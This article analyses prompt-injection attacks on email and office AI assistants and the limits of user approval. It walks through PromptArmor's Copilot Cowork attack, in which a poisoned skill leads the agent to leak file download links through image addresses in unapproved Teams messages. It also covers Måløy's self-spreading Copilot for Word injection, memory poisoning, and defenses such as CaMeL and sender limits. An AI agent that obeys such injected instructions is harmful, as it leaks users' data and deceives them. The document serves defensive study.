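Approval wouldn't have helped against an attack that Håkon Måløy published in July 2026, because the user had asked for the document that turned out to be false. Måløy hid instructions in a Word file (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents*, 2026). When Copilot used the file as a source for a report, it halved every financial figure and copied the instructions into the report in small white text, without telling the user about either change. When Måløy then used the infected report as a source for another, Copilot halved those figures too.

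Microsoft blocked the original wording and upgraded the model, but when Måløy published the attack, he said it still worked with other wording. His attack started with a document, but Copilot in Word can also use emails as sources, so an injected email might be able to start the same chain.

What a search finds can still leak through a loaded web address, which only controls on links and images can stop.

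An attack can continue into later conversations if it plants instructions in the assistant's memory. Radware's ZombieAgent attack could do this in ChatGPT, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

False summaries and notes can also make approval less reliable. Someone who has just read in a summary that a supplier has changed banks will expect a new account number in the next message, so the confirmation will match what they already believe.

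### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft said Copilot Cowork asked for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, made public in May 2026, reported that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

The exemption looks harmless, because a message to oneself doesn't go to an outsider. But the message could include images from an outside server, which Outlook or Teams requested when the user opened it. PromptArmor used this to steal files:

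1. The user uploads a skill, a file of instructions that teaches Cowork how to do a certain kind of task. It contains a prompt injection, which takes up five of its 81 lines.
2. The user asks Cowork to review what they worked on that week, and Cowork loads the skill.
3. The injected lines describe a service that makes document previews. Cowork gets a download link for each of the user's recent files and puts the links into image addresses on the attacker's site.
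4. Cowork posts a Teams message with these images to the user, without asking for approval.
5. The user opens the message. Teams requests the images, and the attacker finds the download links in the requested addresses.

Anyone with one of these links could download the file without logging in, so a web address could expose whole documents even though it has room for only a little text.

The user had little chance of noticing, because Cowork's record of the task listed the Teams action but didn't show the message's contents, even when the user clicked on the action. Users can also schedule a weekly review like this one, in which case the theft could happen every week with nobody watching.

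The attack worked in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that works 80 percent of the time would succeed in all five about a third of the time. The tested attack worked both when Cowork chose automatically between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 and when PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for what the user had worked on.

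This injection came through a poisoned skill file, but an injected email could plausibly do the same. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on the source of the injection, and its *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) lists email among the ways hostile text can reach the agent. An email would probably work less often, because Cowork is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill but only to read an email.

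In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) treats the case as an example of the biggest challenge in designing agents, which is keeping attackers from using them to steal data. PromptArmor presented the exemption as a design risk in Cowork, not a bug, but it also reported to Microsoft a separate vulnerability that let data leave Cowork's isolated environment.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the finding about messages to oneself, and it is unclear whether the exemption still applies. In September, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) still read, "You approve each action before it happens." An organization can check by having a user ask Cowork to send them a harmless message and seeing whether a confirmation appears.

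Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which also stops Cowork from getting download links. But this greatly restricts users, who can then open those files only in a browser and can't print them or use them in the Word and Excel apps. Microsoft could instead remove outside images from messages that Cowork writes, which would inconvenience users very little.

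### Permission given in advance

A user may give a standing permission while looking at a routine update, but that permission also covers whatever an injected email later leads the assistant to do with the same tool.

These permissions now cover more than mail. Microsoft announced in its release notes of 1 December 2026 that Copilot's connectors to outside services, which could previously only read content, can now create, change and delete it. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) explains that Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool.

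Cowork's narrower "Don't ask again" is still risky, because the assistant may read the hostile email later in the same conversation. PromptArmor advises organizations to prohibit the option for sending mail, posting in Teams, scheduling meetings and changing files.

Scheduled tasks have a similar problem. Microsoft says Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when the user sets up a task, so that it can run unattended later. The user then approves a type of action before the emails that will influence it have arrived.

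### When software approves the action

Some products, such as Claude in Auto mode, replace the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic announced on 22 October that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Many paying users therefore now start in a mode that lets Claude send mail without asking.

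Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check worked in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A separate model reviewed each potentially harmful action before it ran. This model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent had read. A prompt injection in that material therefore couldn't influence the reviewing model directly.

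If the check works the same way for Gmail, it should catch an attempt to forward a payroll file to a stranger when the user asked for a summary. A message giving a colleague a false bank account number for a supplier would be much harder to catch, because the reviewing model wouldn't see the supplier's earlier emails with the correct number.

In Anthropic's early tests, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of Claude going beyond what the user authorized, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. This could be a serious weakness for email, where people make broad requests such as "deal with today's mail".

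In a newer test, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through prompt injection in Claude Code with Auto mode on, and none succeeded. But even without Auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test shows mainly that the models themselves resisted these attacks and gives little evidence of how much Auto mode's check adds.

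### What the user doesn't see

A user can judge only what the confirmation shows. If it leaves out a Bcc recipient, an attachment or the quoted thread below a reply, even a careful user may approve a leak. The same can happen if the confirmation shows an attachment's file name but doesn't let the user open the file.

According to Microsoft, Cowork users have to select "Show parameters" to see an action's technical details. Most people will never do that, so anything that matters for the approval decision has to be visible from the start.

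The software should build the preview from the exact message it will send, including all recipients and attachments, rather than from the model's description, which the injected email may have influenced. If anything in the message changes after the user approves it, the software has to ask again.

### How often do people approve?

The best data comes from Claude Code, which asks programmers for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93 percent of these requests, then reported 97 percent in August 2026.

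A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 percent of requests. Anthropic suspects that people approve out of habit, partly because the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes. That comparison is only suggestive, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

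Anthropic also measured carelessness more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one ordinary request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

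Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

These figures don't carry over directly to email. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. An email is also easier to read than a command, and most people approve far fewer emails in a day than a programmer approves commands. People should therefore be better at checking email. But the dangerous commands were obvious, while a message with a false account number looks like ordinary office mail. Anthropic also published the study to support a new default that asks users less often.

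The study does show that clicking "approve" isn't good evidence that somebody has read the request, and that people pay less attention as requests pile up. Both could easily be true of email approvals. People also turn prompts off when they can. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for commands.

### How much risk is left?

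A simple calculation shows how much depends on attention. Suppose a user properly inspects a share *i* of the confirmations and spots a share *d* of the harmful ones among those. The share of harmful requests that the user approves is then

*m* = 1 − *i* · *d*

If the user inspects half of the confirmations and spots 80 percent of the bad ones among them, 60 percent of all bad ones still pass (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6). All the numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured.

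| Confirmations inspected | Bad ones spotted when inspected | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% |

In the second row, the user spots every bad message they look at, but half still get through because the user doesn't look at them. Asking for approval of harmless actions less often may therefore help more than teaching users what to look for. The last row represents a message that looks normal, such as one that gives a colleague a false account number. Reading it carefully helps little because the mistake isn't visible in the message.

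These percentages apply only after an injected email has deceived the model, so the share of emails that succeed is lower.

An attack may also produce several approval requests. If the user judged three requests independently, each with the same 60 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent. In practice, a user who notices one message to a stranger will probably become suspicious of the others, so an attacker may do better with a single message that looks ordinary.

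### Removing the send tool, or limiting who receives mail

Some protections don't depend on anyone paying attention. The most reliable one against theft by email is to give the assistant no way to send email, whether through a send tool or a browser logged in to the mailbox. The user then sends each message from their own mail program. This is a small inconvenience for a person who sends ten emails a day, but it rules out an assistant that answers customers overnight. An injected email can still cause poisoned drafts, false summaries, bad filters and leaks through web addresses.

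Proton Bridge MCP, a tool that connects AI assistants to Proton Mail, combines several limits of this kind. Its maker, Considus, describes them in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), which is not an independent test.

The software has three settings. With `readonly`, the assistant gets no tool that can change mail or files. With `organise`, it can file, label and draft, but gets none of the five tools that send mail. With `full`, it gets every tool. The maker prefers to leave a tool out rather than rely on the assistant to refuse to use it, because a persuasive email might get the model to use it anyway.

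With the `full` setting, ordinary software limits who can receive mail. It records where each address first appeared. The assistant can write to an address from a From, To, Cc or Reply-To field, but not to one that appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a configuration file that the assistant can't change. If an injected email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an address that isn't allowed, the software blocks the forwarding even if the model tries to comply.

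As described, this rule has a large gap. The assistant may write to the stranger, whose address is in the injected email's From field, and to any other address the stranger puts in the Cc or Reply-To field. Allowing only people the user has personally written to before would block the stranger, but the assistant could no longer answer a new customer without the user's approval.

Neither version would stop a false message to a colleague or an email worm that spreads between known contacts.

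Proton Bridge MCP also asks for confirmation before sending, but the assistant reports the user's consent by setting `confirmed=true`. The maker calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a deceived assistant could set the value without the user's consent. In products where the software waits for the user to click, the assistant can't bypass approval this way.

### Separating reading from acting

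A developer can also split the assistant in two. One part reads strangers' mail but has no tools, while the other can search and send but never sees the original emails. OpenClaw recommends a similar arrangement.

How much protection this gives depends on what the reader can pass to the acting part. A free-text summary can still carry a false claim or even an instruction. Fixed fields, such as a date, an amount or a category from a short list, leave very little room for an instruction. But the amount can still be false, and the acting part can't write a thoughtful reply to an email when it receives only a few fields from it.

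Microsoft offers administrators a simpler form of separation, a preview setting that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The setting was off by default in August 2026. When it's on, a stranger's email should never reach the model, but Copilot also can't help with mail from customers, which is much of what many employees receive. An injected email from a colleague's hijacked account would presumably still get through.

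### Tracking where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed this separation further in CaMeL, a system they proposed in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

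Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested. A model writes a program that finds Bob's latest email, gets the name of the document from it, finds the file and sends it to Bob. The model writes the program without reading any mail, so an injected email can't add a step that forwards the payroll file to a stranger.

The email might still change a value. For example, an attacker who had taken over Bob's account could name the payroll file as the document Bob wants. The software would have a record that the name came from an email and that Bob isn't allowed to see the file, so it could refuse to send it or ask the user. Users would then see confirmations mainly when doubtful data is about to affect a sensitive action, and they may read them more carefully because there are fewer.

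CaMeL doesn't protect a summary from false information, since the attack changes only the text that the user reads. It also needs somebody to write good rules about who may see what, and many firms don't know who may see even their shared folders. If the user makes an open-ended request, such as to do whatever today's emails require, the model can't write the whole program before anyone has read those emails.

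### The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

An assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches private messages and sends replies has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The most useful email assistants do all three, so even under this rule they still depend on approval, despite its weaknesses.

A developer can avoid this by splitting the work into separate sessions. The assistant reads new mail in a session where it can't send or change anything, then starts again with an empty context to write to people the user names. This stops an injected email from directly causing theft or deletion. Replying becomes awkward, because the session that can send hasn't read the message it is answering. The separation fails if the assistant keeps a memory, because a false note saved in the reading session would still be there in the session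 that can send.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people whom attackers are especially likely to target, such as executives. At launch, it limited ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages and turned off some features. With it on, an attack like ShadowLeak would fail because ChatGPT wouldn't contact the attacker's server. Spelling out a secret through a series of public pages should also fail, because the attacker couldn't see which stored copies ChatGPT opened.

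With the setting on, users lose access to live web pages and to the features OpenAI turned off. An injected email can still cause a false summary. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions stay available, so data can still leave by email if they allow a mail app to send messages.

### Marta presses Send

Marta still has to approve the email to her colleague. She reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong with the name, the invoice or the amount. She had read in that morning's summary that the supplier had changed banks, so the new account number doesn't surprise her, and she sends the email.

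A rule about recipients wouldn't have helped, because Marta writes to this colleague every week. Without a send tool, the assistant would have left the same text in her drafts, and she would have sent it herself. Even if a separate reader had passed on only fixed fields, one of them could have contained the false account number.

Software that tracked where the account number came from could have held the message. It would have found one number in the supplier's earlier invoices and a different one in an email from a sender Marta had never written to. The confirmation could then have shown Marta both numbers and who had sent each one. Wu and colleagues' guard does a similar check when it verifies a reported mailbox fault with the mail provider.

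Her firm's assistant doesn't do this, so her colleague is the last person who can stop the payment, by calling the supplier on the number from an old invoice before changing the account.
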